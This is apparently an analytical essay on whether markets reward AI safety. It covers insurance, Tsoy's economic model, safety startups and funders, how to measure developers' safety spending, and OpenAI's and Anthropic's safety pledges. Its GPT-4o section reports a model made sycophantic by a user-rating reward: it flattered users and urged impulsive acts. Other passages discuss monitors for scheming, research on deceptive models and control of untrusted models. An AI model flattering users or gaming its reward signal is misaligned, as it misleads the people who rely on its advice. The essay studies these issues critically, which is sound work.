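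Insurers could encourage safety by charging less to companies that use safer systems. Instead, some major insurers have started to exclude AI from their general liability policies because they can't estimate the risks. A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI, but CNAS describes that market as underdeveloped.

#### Whether accidents cost developers sales

It is hard to tell whether developers lose business after an accident. As of April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had no public share price. Google and Meta are publicly traded, but they earn so much outside AI that a chatbot scandal may barely affect their share prices. Contracts between developers and large companies are mostly private.

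A developer that doubles its revenue in a year could lose a tenth of its customers over a safety incident without a dip in sales. Rising revenue therefore doesn't show that buyers ignore such incidents. Contract renewal rates before and after an incident would be better evidence, ideally compared with rates at a rival that had no incident.

### A model in which safety makes money

Tsoy shows how a developer could profit from safety even if nobody blamed it for accidents. In Tsoy's example, competing travel agencies build customer-service chatbots on one developer's language model. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a model that causes fewer of these accidents.

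The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm negotiates with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do for its own product.
4. The firms compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

At each stage, everyone knows what happened earlier and tries to maximise their own profit.

#### The cost of accidents

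A firm's cost for each unit it sells, such as one booking, is

c = a + b/n^β

Here a is the cost of a booking with a perfectly trained model, including accidents that no amount of training would prevent. The term b is the extra accident cost per booking with no additional safety training. The amount of safety training, n, is measured in useful training examples. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents become rarer as n grows.

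Suppose a is $1.00, b is $2.00 and β is 0.5. A booking then costs $1.20 with 100 examples, $1.10 with 400 and $1.02 with 10,000. Halving the accident cost always takes four times as many examples, so at some point more training isn't worth the money.

Both sides contribute to n, according to the formula

n = k + P^ρ

where k is the number of examples the firm collects itself. P is the number the provider collects, plus one to represent the safety the model started with. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because general examples from the provider are less useful to a travel agency than examples from its own customers. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the agency's.

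An agency keeps adding examples until the next one costs more than it saves. If each example costs λ, and the agency loses A in profit for every dollar added to its cost per booking, that happens when

n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

So an agency trains more when accidents are expensive, when examples are cheap, and when its profit depends heavily on its costs.

#### Why competing firms invest more than their industry would want

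An agency gains more from cutting its own costs than the industry gains as a whole. Having fewer accidents lowers an agency's costs, so it can sell more, but some of its new customers come from other agencies and are not a gain for the industry.

The size of this effect depends on how many firms there are and how similar their products are, which Tsoy measures on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For five agencies with a similarity of 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that 57 percent of what an agency gains by cutting its costs comes out of its rivals' profits. If β is 1, each agency aims for 53 percent more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit.

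Competition led labs to cut corners in the racing models, but here it makes firms more careful because having fewer accidents wins them customers. Which effect is stronger for a real developer probably depends on whether its customers notice accidents sooner than they notice a rival's more capable model.

But agencies can invest more than would maximise industry profit and still invest too little. Tsoy also calculates the level that would maximise "market welfare", which adds consumers' gains from buying the product to the industry's profits. Five agencies with a similarity of 0.5 invest less than this, and it takes eight to invest more. Even market welfare doesn't directly count the harm accidents do to consumers.

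More competition doesn't always mean more safety either, because it also shrinks each firm's profits, which leaves the firm with less to gain from cutting costs. In the same example, each of the five agencies aims for 17 percent less training than it would if there were only two.

#### Why the provider may invest less

Safety training by the provider helps every agency at once, so it should be good value for the industry as a whole. But the provider pays for the training before it bargains with each agency separately, and each agency keeps some of what it gains, so the provider collects only part of the benefit. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid for more training, but no single negotiation can bring that about.

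Suppose the provider charges subscriptions and captures half of each agency's gain, and ρ is 0.5. If the agencies also do some training of their own, the provider collects only a quarter of the examples that would be best for the industry. The finished chatbots are just as safe because the agencies make up the difference themselves, though they pay more as a result.

If the provider does so much training that the agencies stop doing their own, its decisions do affect how safe the chatbots are. It may then invest too little or too much for the industry as a whole, because each agency will also pay for the chance to take customers from its rivals. With β at 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the provider collects 24 percent fewer examples than would be best for the industry if there are two agencies, and 11 percent more if there are five.

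Tsoy argues that having several providers, or free models that anyone can download, would lower fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety. This assumes that agencies face costs when they change provider. Without those costs, providers would cut prices until none of them made money from serving customers. Leike's remark that customers can easily switch between models is a reason to doubt that assumption.

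#### What the model leaves out

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training. This is a large omission for anyone who hopes the market will pay for safety. In the model, a firm pays for its accidents as they happen, in proportion to how much it uses the AI. A company that contributed to an engineered pandemic could lose no more than it owned, a tiny part of the damage, and most of the victims would never have been its customers.

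Tsoy also assumes in the model that extra safety training won't make a product less useful, because firms have already chosen the balance they want between safety and usefulness, and more data only helps them get closer to it. This is reasonable when the safety problem is bad legal advice. It is less reasonable for a filter that protects strangers and annoys customers, because the firm may prefer very little filtering.

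The model explains well why a travel agency would pay for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it. Tsoy also uses it to study minimum safety rules, which raise investment but can cut profits enough to drive firms away from AI.

### When users reward worse behaviour

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, the company had noticed the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

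OpenAI explained how its training had produced this. During one stage, the company scores the model's answers using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT.

The weight given to each signal matters. For example, the main signal might give an honest answer 8 points and a flattering answer 5, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90 percent of the score, the honest answer wins 7.6 to 5.4. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins 7 to 6, and training makes the model more flattering.

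These numbers are invented, but OpenAI gives a similar explanation. It believes that the new signal and several other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. It did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but no test before release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts, and later called that "the wrong call".

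This account comes from OpenAI, which described its explanation of the training as an early assessment. It didn't publish the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery they caused. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent the part where it overruled its own experts.

The market arguably worked in this case, since people complained and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but the flattery was obvious. Milder flattery could have scored well with users and stayed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it won't help someone who remains happy for years with a chatbot that agrees with all their bad ideas. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a rare problem would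 affect a lot of people.

When an AI model flatters its users, the harm falls on the customers, who approved of the product, so it isn't an externality. Economists would describe it as an information problem, because users can judge whether an answer is pleasant more easily than whether it is good advice.

#### How consumers differ from businesses

CNAS expects consumers to demand less safety than businesses do. Companies that sell to consumers typically earn money from advertising, small subscriptions, shopping links or selling data, so they try to attract as many users as possible and keep them engaged. Consumers worry about hackers stealing their personal details, but less about whether a service they use makes cyberattacks easier in general. They have also shown little interest in learning how other online services use their data.

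A business buyer can resist flattery better than an individual consumer, because the person who signs the contract is usually not the person chatting with the model, and the company will notice if its employees keep getting bad advice. The mix of customers may therefore affect which failures a developer fixes first. By this reasoning, Anthropic should face more pressure than OpenAI to make its models reliable, although this doesn't show that it responds to the pressure.

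### What governments want from AI

CNAS expects government customers to be even more cautious than businesses, particularly in military and national security work, where unpredictable systems are unwelcome. Governments are also more likely than other customers to care about catastrophes, because they have to deal with the consequences. A government could require safety features in all the AI it buys, and these might then become standard across the industry.

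But governments can also want fewer safeguards. A military may pay for a model that follows orders reliably and also pay the developer to remove safeguards against misuse that limit what it can order. CNAS says the contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about removing such limits. A police force might likewise object to restrictions on surveillance.

### Companies that sell safety

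Some companies sell only safety products and services. Clients pay security testing firms to attack their AI systems and report the weaknesses before criminals find them. The tester depends on the client for its next contract, which is a problem for anyone else who wants to rely on the results. Monitoring companies sell software that tracks what a client's AI agents do and can block actions the client hasn't authorised. Interpretability companies sell tools for examining the calculations inside a model to work out why it behaves as it does. These tools are most useful to people who train or modify models, so they have fewer potential buyers.

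Monitoring has attracted ordinary venture capital. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Runlayer, a company that helps businesses control their AI agents, had raised $30 million. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla reportedly wanted as much of the round as he could get.

Investors who care about AI risk have also backed companies that sell cybersecurity services. Asymmetric Security uses AI to automate investigations of cyberattacks. According to Entrepreneur First's *2026-Q1 Portfolio News* (2026), the company raised $4.2 million in a first funding round led by Susa Ventures, with money from Halcyon Ventures, Overlook Ventures and individual investors. Any company that gets hacked could use this service, even if it uses no AI. The closer a safety company's product is to ordinary cybersecurity, the more easily the company should find customers.

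A funding round shows what investors expect a company to earn, and they may be wrong. Creative Strategies warns that demand for AI security is easier to see than the revenue it will bring. Many businesses may get what they need by using more features of security products they already own, in which case the money would go to established software companies.

#### Halcyon Futures and other investors with a mission

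Halcyon Ventures is the investment fund of Halcyon Futures, which Mike McCormick founded after leaving venture capital to work on AI safety. The Delphi Podcast, which interviewed him, describes the organisation as "nonprofit first, fund second". Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to who funds AI safety, lists three kinds of support:

| Type of support | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants to people changing careers | Up to $500,000 |
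| Grants to start nonprofits | Up to $3 million |
| Investments in companies | Up to $5 million, sometimes much more |

Halcyon can therefore give grants to projects that won't find customers and invest in ones that might. According to Granted AI, a grants directory, Halcyon's fund has invested in at least 13 companies.

Halcyon says it has helped launch 30 organisations and companies, which have since raised $500 million. That is an average of almost $17 million each, though a few large successes could account for most of it. The total combines nonprofits with companies, so it doesn't show how much came from investors who expected a profit. It may not include any money from customers.

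Large foundations have started to invest as well. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the largest funder of AI safety outside the companies, announced in October 2026 that it expects to make several investments in AI and biosecurity companies over the coming years. According to Manifund, Coefficient will normally give its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The charity says Coefficient expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027, although nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

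Coefficient gives the shares away because it also funds work on AI policy. A foundation that owned part of a testing company could profit from a law that made developers buy tests. Even if it supported the law for good reasons, the law's opponents could easily object that the foundation stood to profit.

Investing has an advantage over grants, since a company that finds customers no longer needs its funder. But serving those customers may change what the company does. A team that sets out to detect deceptive AI systems could find that its customers mainly want to stop employees from pasting confidential documents into a chatbot. If the team switches to that work, it will survive, but research on detecting deception will still need funding.

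### Safety work without a buyer

Some safety research still depends on grants even though it sounds like a product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by frontier developers, gave more than $5 million to 11 projects through its AI Safety Fund. One grant funded Apollo Research's work on monitors to detect scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the monitors as "black box", meaning that they judge a system without looking inside it.

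Runlayer's single round raised nearly six times as much as all 11 projects received. Runlayer and Apollo both work on monitoring AI agents. A business can see the risk that an agent will delete its files, and it can pay to prevent that. The risk that an agent is scheming is harder to see, and most of the benefit of a working monitor may go to people outside the business. If scheming began to cost companies money, they would have a reason to buy the monitors, but only after some of the harm had happened.

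Research that every developer could use is a public good, so it is also hard to sell. A company can sell access to its monitoring software, but it can't easily charge for the discovery that a certain training method makes models more deceptive.

Developers also use models they never sell. Frontier developers already have their own models write code for the next ones, and CNAS suggests that a company might use a model privately to trade shares or design drugs. No customer or outside tester would see such a model, and the company might spend less on safeguards because it expects only its own staff to use it. CNAS describes a hypothetical biotech company that automates its research in secret and accidentally creates a dangerous pathogen. Fewer people can misuse a model that is kept private, but someone could still leak or steal it, and no customer is paying to prevent that.

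A developer may train a publicly downloadable model to refuse dangerous requests, but CNAS notes that people with enough technical skill can remove the safeguards. The safeguards also mostly protect people who don't use the model, so few customers would pay for better ones.

A developer that wants to do this work has to fund it from its other revenue or from investors' money.

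## What AI developers spend on safety

The Future of Life Institute surveys AI developers as part of grading nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has run the survey three times since 2025. One question asks how many full-time researchers and engineers work mainly on technical safety. Five companies answered the 2026 survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, reporting "10+".

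Nobody can compare two developers using one number. That leaves indirect measures, mainly staff, computing power and published papers, and all three can mislead.

### Safety staff

OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in mid-2025, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not, according to the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). In 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta replied, but xAI had stopped. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral as the other companies that didn't respond. Only OpenAI and Z.ai have answered all three times.

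| Developer | What is known about safety staff | Status and date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Eight areas of work under two leaders, no total | Disclosed, 2026 |
| Anthropic | Four named teams "and more", no total | Disclosed, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Answered the survey but apparently left this question blank | 2026 |
| Meta | Two named teams, no total | Disclosed, 2026 |
| Z.ai | 20 to 30 people, then 10 or more | Disclosed, October 2025 and 2026 |
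| Alibaba Cloud | One team for its Qwen models and a company security team, no total | Described by outsiders, 2026 |
| xAI | "No evidence of a meaningful safety team" | Judged by outside reviewers, 2026 |

The judgement about xAI came from academics and policy experts whom the institute recruited to grade the companies. They worked mainly from public evidence, so they could have missed a team that xAI never mentioned in public. Still, a company with a large safety team would have little reason to hide it.

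Z.ai counted different teams in 2025 and 2026, so the apparent halving of its safety staff in less than a year doesn't show that the staff shrank. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the company counted its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Post-training turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and much of that work is ordinary product development. In 2026 Z.ai counted only its Safety Center, which works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules. The figure "10+" is also imprecise, since it could mean 11 people or 25.

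Every safety headcount has the same problem, because an engineer who spends two days a week on content filters may count as one safety employee, two-fifths of one, or none. The institute sensibly asked companies to count each person once, in their main team, and to separate product safety from research on future systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta responded with team names and links instead.

Outside estimates of AI developers' safety work rely on guesses. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates how many people work on AI safety. In the comments, its author said he had guessed what fraction of each non-technical organisation's staff worked on safety, and that some guesses may have been too high. A reader asked why the post counted Google DeepMind among the non-technical groups but left out Anthropic and OpenAI, which also have governance teams,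 and the author agreed to include more developers. Because the total depends on these guesses and on which developers are counted, it gives a rough size for the field but is too rough to compare how many safety researchers each company employs.

Even an accurate headcount would leave out the staff's resources. Fifty researchers with a large allocation of chips can run experiments on the newest models, but without one they may have to study small models or wait. Headcounts will also mean less as AI systems do more of the research. One of the eight areas OpenAI listed is "Automating Alignment", and if that works, a team could do far more safety research without hiring anyone.

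### Computing power

Computing power is harder to relabel than staff time, at least in total, because somebody pays for the chips. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, so each percentage point was about $90 million, but the main cost categories in its prospectus don't include safety. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge from 2023 doesn't show what the company spent, and the 5 percent safety share in Gan's models is an assumption.

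Developers have also become less open about computing in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal about their models, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Computing resources were among the major gaps in disclosure.

#### Why the boundary matters here too

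OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it uses a frontier-class reasoning model, running at its highest effort setting, to monitor the coding agents its staff use. The model reads the agents' full conversations, including their reasoning and tool calls, and alerts staff to actions that may go against the user's wishes or company rules.

Monitoring OpenAI's coding agents is safety work that probably uses a lot of computing, and the amount grows with the business. If the agents write ten times as much code next year, the monitor will have roughly ten times as much to process, even if nobody at the company has decided to do more for safety. A developer that counted monitoring as safety spending could therefore report that safety's share of spending was steady or rising while giving researchers no more computing to study how to control future models.

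#### How the share can fall while spending rises

When a developer's total spending grows fast, the share that goes to safety can fall a lot without the amount spent on safety falling.

Take an invented developer with a computing bill of $9 billion for half a year, which is close to Anthropic's. Suppose 5 percent of it goes to safety. Gan's race model assumes that a developer's computing power doubles every six months. If the bill doubled at the same pace and the safety share fell to 3 percent, the accounts would look like this:

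| | First half-year | Second half-year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing bill | $9.00 billion | $18.00 billion | +100% |
| Safety share | 5% | 3% | −40% |
| Safety computing | $0.45 billion | $0.54 billion | +20% |
| Everything else | $8.55 billion | $17.46 billion | +104% |

If a company doubles its total spending while cutting the share for safety from 5 percent to 3 percent, its safety spending rises by 20 percent. The company's press office could accurately report that increase, and a critic a 40 percent cut in the safety share. Safety spending would have fallen only if the share had dropped below 2.5 percent. In general, if the total grows by a factor of G, safety spending falls only if the share drops below 1/G of its previous value.

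Gan's doubling rate is a modelling assumption, and a real bill would probably grow more slowly than computing power because chips improve. The more slowly the bill grows, the less the safety share can fall before safety spending itself falls. If the bill in the example grew by only half, to $13.5 billion, a 3 percent share would be $405 million, a cut in dollars as well as in share.

Whether the share of spending that goes to safety matters more than the amount depends on the work. Writing a good test for whether a model helps people make pathogens costs roughly the same however many customers the developer has, so the amount matters more. The share matters more for research on controlling new abilities, because a developer that doubles its capability research will probably produce new abilities faster, and its safety research is likely to fall further behind if it grows by only 20 percent.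 The share is therefore the better measure for the argument about racing, though companies have less reason to advertise it when their budgets are growing.

### What the companies publish

Research papers are public, so counting them gives the best detail on what kinds of safety work developers do. The most useful baseline is the 2024 review by Delaney and colleagues, which covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024.

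They read the research posts on each company's website and ran a program that searched a large public archive of research papers for titles containing safety-related terms. They considered a paper if one of the companies had published it on its website or if its first author worked there. They then read the titles and abstracts, and sometimes the whole paper, to decide which papers met their definition of safety research. They put each of the 80 that did into the single category that fitted best, and used a language model to check their choices.

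They also asked how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. The table summarises both results.

| Topic | Papers | Why a company might or might not pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Attracts talented staff and may lead to better models, but could bring regulation closer |
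| Robustness to unusual inputs or attacks | 10 | Lets companies sell AI for higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Supports claims of safety and helps satisfy regulators |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Could make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes answers more reliable, though some methods are still very theoretical |
| New designs that are safe from the start | 2 | Slow, speculative and likely to be less capable at first |
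| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Helps with privacy law but adds little to the product |
| Small demonstrations of deception and similar faults | 1 | Could alarm the public and increase legal risk |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | When several systems fail together, nobody knows whom to blame |
| Controlling models that may work against their developer | 0 | Attracts little publicity, but could let a company use models it doesn't fully trust |

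The top four topics make up 69 of the 80 papers, and a company can expect some commercial or regulatory benefit from each. Interpretability fits this pattern least. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's values and history more than its commercial interests.

One proposed explanation for the near absence of deception research is legal risk. A researcher who builds a small model that lies, to test whether safety training removes the behaviour, gives regulators better evidence that AI systems can deceive people, but may also create a record that the company knew about the problem. If a customer is later harmed, a court may find it easier to call the company negligent. Looking for faults can therefore increase a developer's legal risk, on top of the cost of the research. Anthropic's researchers pioneered this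 work anyway, so these incentives don't fully determine what developers study.

The incentives can also change. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more research on controlling untrusted models if outsiders showed that it was promising. By October 2025 OpenAI was listing "Safety oversight & control" among its areas of work, and its monitor for coding agents is a practical example of such control. Team names are weak evidence of how much work teams do, but the prediction seems to have been right so far.

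A zero in the table may not mean that a developer did no research on a topic. Google DeepMind had already produced Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI agents cooperate, but the search missed it because of details such as the wording of titles and the first author's employer. An error in the team's code also left some papers out of an earlier version, which they corrected in September 2024. They considered unpublished research a potentially larger problem, and analyzed incentives partly to allow for it.

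#### A wider count in 2025

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader definition than the previous count, including bias, privacy, policy and harms from products already in use. It covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025.

The study started with 9,439 papers on generative AI. A keyword search for terms such as "safety", "bias" and "oversight" cut these by roughly half, and a language model then filtered out about two-thirds of the rest. That left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The companies contributed to 383 of them and the universities to 795.

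The universities published about twice as many safety papers as the companies, but safety papers made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers (16 percent) than of the universities' (12 percent). Strauss and colleagues adjusted these shares for authorship, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

The 16 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of research money that goes to safety, because companies choose what to publish. They may be more willing to publish safety work than methods that improve their models, which would make 16 percent too high. Safety work that they keep private has the opposite effect.

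The study's paper counts are a poor measure of effort. Many of the institutions published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was steepest at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons, so a count could fall while the research programme grew. Google DeepMind also wrote 969 papers on generative AI after the authorship adjustment, about 15 times as many as OpenAI, but OpenAI's papers received nearly four times as many citations each. The data also seem to lack the final paper on InstructGPT, which had about 13,000 citations.

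#### What companies leave out

Strauss and colleagues were mainly worried about harm from AI systems after release. They searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to high-stakes uses and risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Four percent of company papers matched, compared with 6 percent of university papers. Six company papers covered behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, and no paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

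The keyword lists were short. The keywords given for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper about diagnosing patients might not have matched. The 4 percent is probably an underestimate, but the two-point gap between companies and universities is less likely to result from the choice of keywords, since the same lists applied to both.

Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, yet developers spend money on filters such as Anthropic's classifiers. Counting papers therefore misses safety work that may be expensive, because that work goes into running a product and is rarely written up.

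Strauss and colleagues think the gaps have two causes. One is that companies have an economic reason not to publish what they find in their own logs, since evidence of bias or manipulation could end up in a lawsuit. The other is that concern about existential risk has drawn researchers towards dangers inside the model and away from the ways people use it.

That second claim seems to conflict with the findings of Delaney and colleagues, who found hardly any papers on deception or power-seeking, the dangers that people worried about existential risk talk about most. The difference comes largely from how Strauss and colleagues define "alignment". They include deception and power-seeking along with all the work that makes models helpful and well behaved, so a large alignment category can contain very little research on deception. The two studies are compatible if companies mostly publish on training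 and testing models, and much less on either deliberate deception or everyday harm to users.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

Independent ratings don't show how much companies spend on safety, because they grade what companies do and say, and a company can do quite well on a small budget. The 2026 Future of Life Institute index has 37 indicators, none with budgets, shares of computing power or staff numbers in its title. The index does cover whether companies publish research on extreme risks and support outside researchers. Among its main recommendations to the companies, the closest to a demand about spending is that xAI build a substantial safety team.

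The index also grades safety frameworks, in which developers set out which dangers they will test for and how they will respond to any they find. The four headings are identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and deciding who is responsible. Several companies published fuller frameworks in 2026 as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. The reviewers criticised some for lacking measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear lines of authority. Even with all of these, a framework could fail if the company gave its testers too few staff or chips to do what the framework promises.

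A disclosure that let outsiders compare developers would need at least the following:

- Computing power used for capability research, serving customers, safety research and running safeguards, both as amounts and as shares of the total.
- Safety staff, with each person counted once, and product safety separate from research on future systems.
- Money paid to outside testers and researchers.
- The same definitions every year, with the old figures restated whenever a definition changes.

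Reporting safety research separately from safeguards and product reliability matters most, because a single figure for safety's share of spending would tempt companies to count ordinary product work, such as training on human feedback, as safety. Separate categories would reduce that incentive, but an outside auditor would still have to check borderline cases.

Developers can reasonably object that a detailed account of their computing would help rivals. To address a similar problem with data on how people use AI products, Strauss and colleagues suggest letting verified academics see limited samples, accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators demand the rest. Spending figures are much less sensitive than users' conversations, so a similar system should work for them, perhaps with totals published a year late.

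Some developers might benefit from publishing figures on their capability research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it easier to hold back when they can see each other's progress. Reliable, recent figures would give rivals some of that information, though figures published a year late would be little use for this.

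## What developers did when safety cost them time or money

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish what they spend on safety, but several times since 2023 they have had to choose in public between safety and computing power, speed or a new product. Those choices are better evidence of their priorities than staff lists or paper counts.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, for use over four years. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team, which was meant to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

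The pledge was for a fixed amount of computing, so it would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total each year as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled annually, that share would have fallen from 20 percent in July 2023 to just over 1 percent by July 2027.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other teams. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. Those people also said that OpenAI never explained how to count the 20 percent. The team might have been due an equal amount each year, or very little until the fourth year. Because there was no schedule, nobody outside OpenAI could tell that it was falling behind on the pledge until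 insiders spoke to the press.

When he left OpenAI, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The May 2025 edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The 2023 text also required Anthropic to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

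The promise always had an exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy, it could do so if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

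Anthropic's public promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy made the company pay for safety while the safeguards were affordable. In May 2025 it activated safeguards called ASL-3, meant to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that researchers developed the constitutional classifiers largely because the policy pressured them to. These filters were expensive to run at first.

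The next level would have required far more. People at Anthropic generally understood it to mean protecting the company's models from theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the capabilities requiring this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in time except by pausing development, "potentially for years", or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The research institute RAND had also concluded that security against the most capable states was not yet possible.

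On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 (2026). It kept its existing safeguards but turned the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix sets out when the company would still hold back, and defines a "highly capable" model as roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
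|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | To match their safety or better it, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

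The table leaves out the case that matters most in models of racing, in which a careless rival is close behind, and Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. It later softened this position. In the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the table doesn't cover.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. By April it had met two of these goals, which were to launch ambitious security research projects and to finish an internal report on data retention. Starting projects is much easier than getting results from them, and Anthropic then replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

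#### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in its announcement. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so they made a weak case for action by governments or other companies. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. In the policy, Anthropic added that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

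Karnofsky's more interesting reason is that Anthropic's policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have forced it to slow down or stop, at great cost. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call. But this pressure is a serious flaw in any promise to pause after a bad test result, because the company that would lose the money also runs the test. Outside testers would reduce the problem, but Anthropic promises an outside review only when it has heavily redacted a risk report on a highly capable model, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

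Critics were angrier about the broken trust than about the reasoning. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many observers now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but not to do anything that would much interfere with its business plans.

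Williams and Freund were at first critical of Anthropic weakening its promise to pause, but ended up mildly in favour. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and thought it better to admit that than to keep the promise and then use the exception. Their point about honesty seems right, but they also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting.

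### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy is its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version required adequate safeguards for a model that reached the "Critical" level of danger, even during development. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

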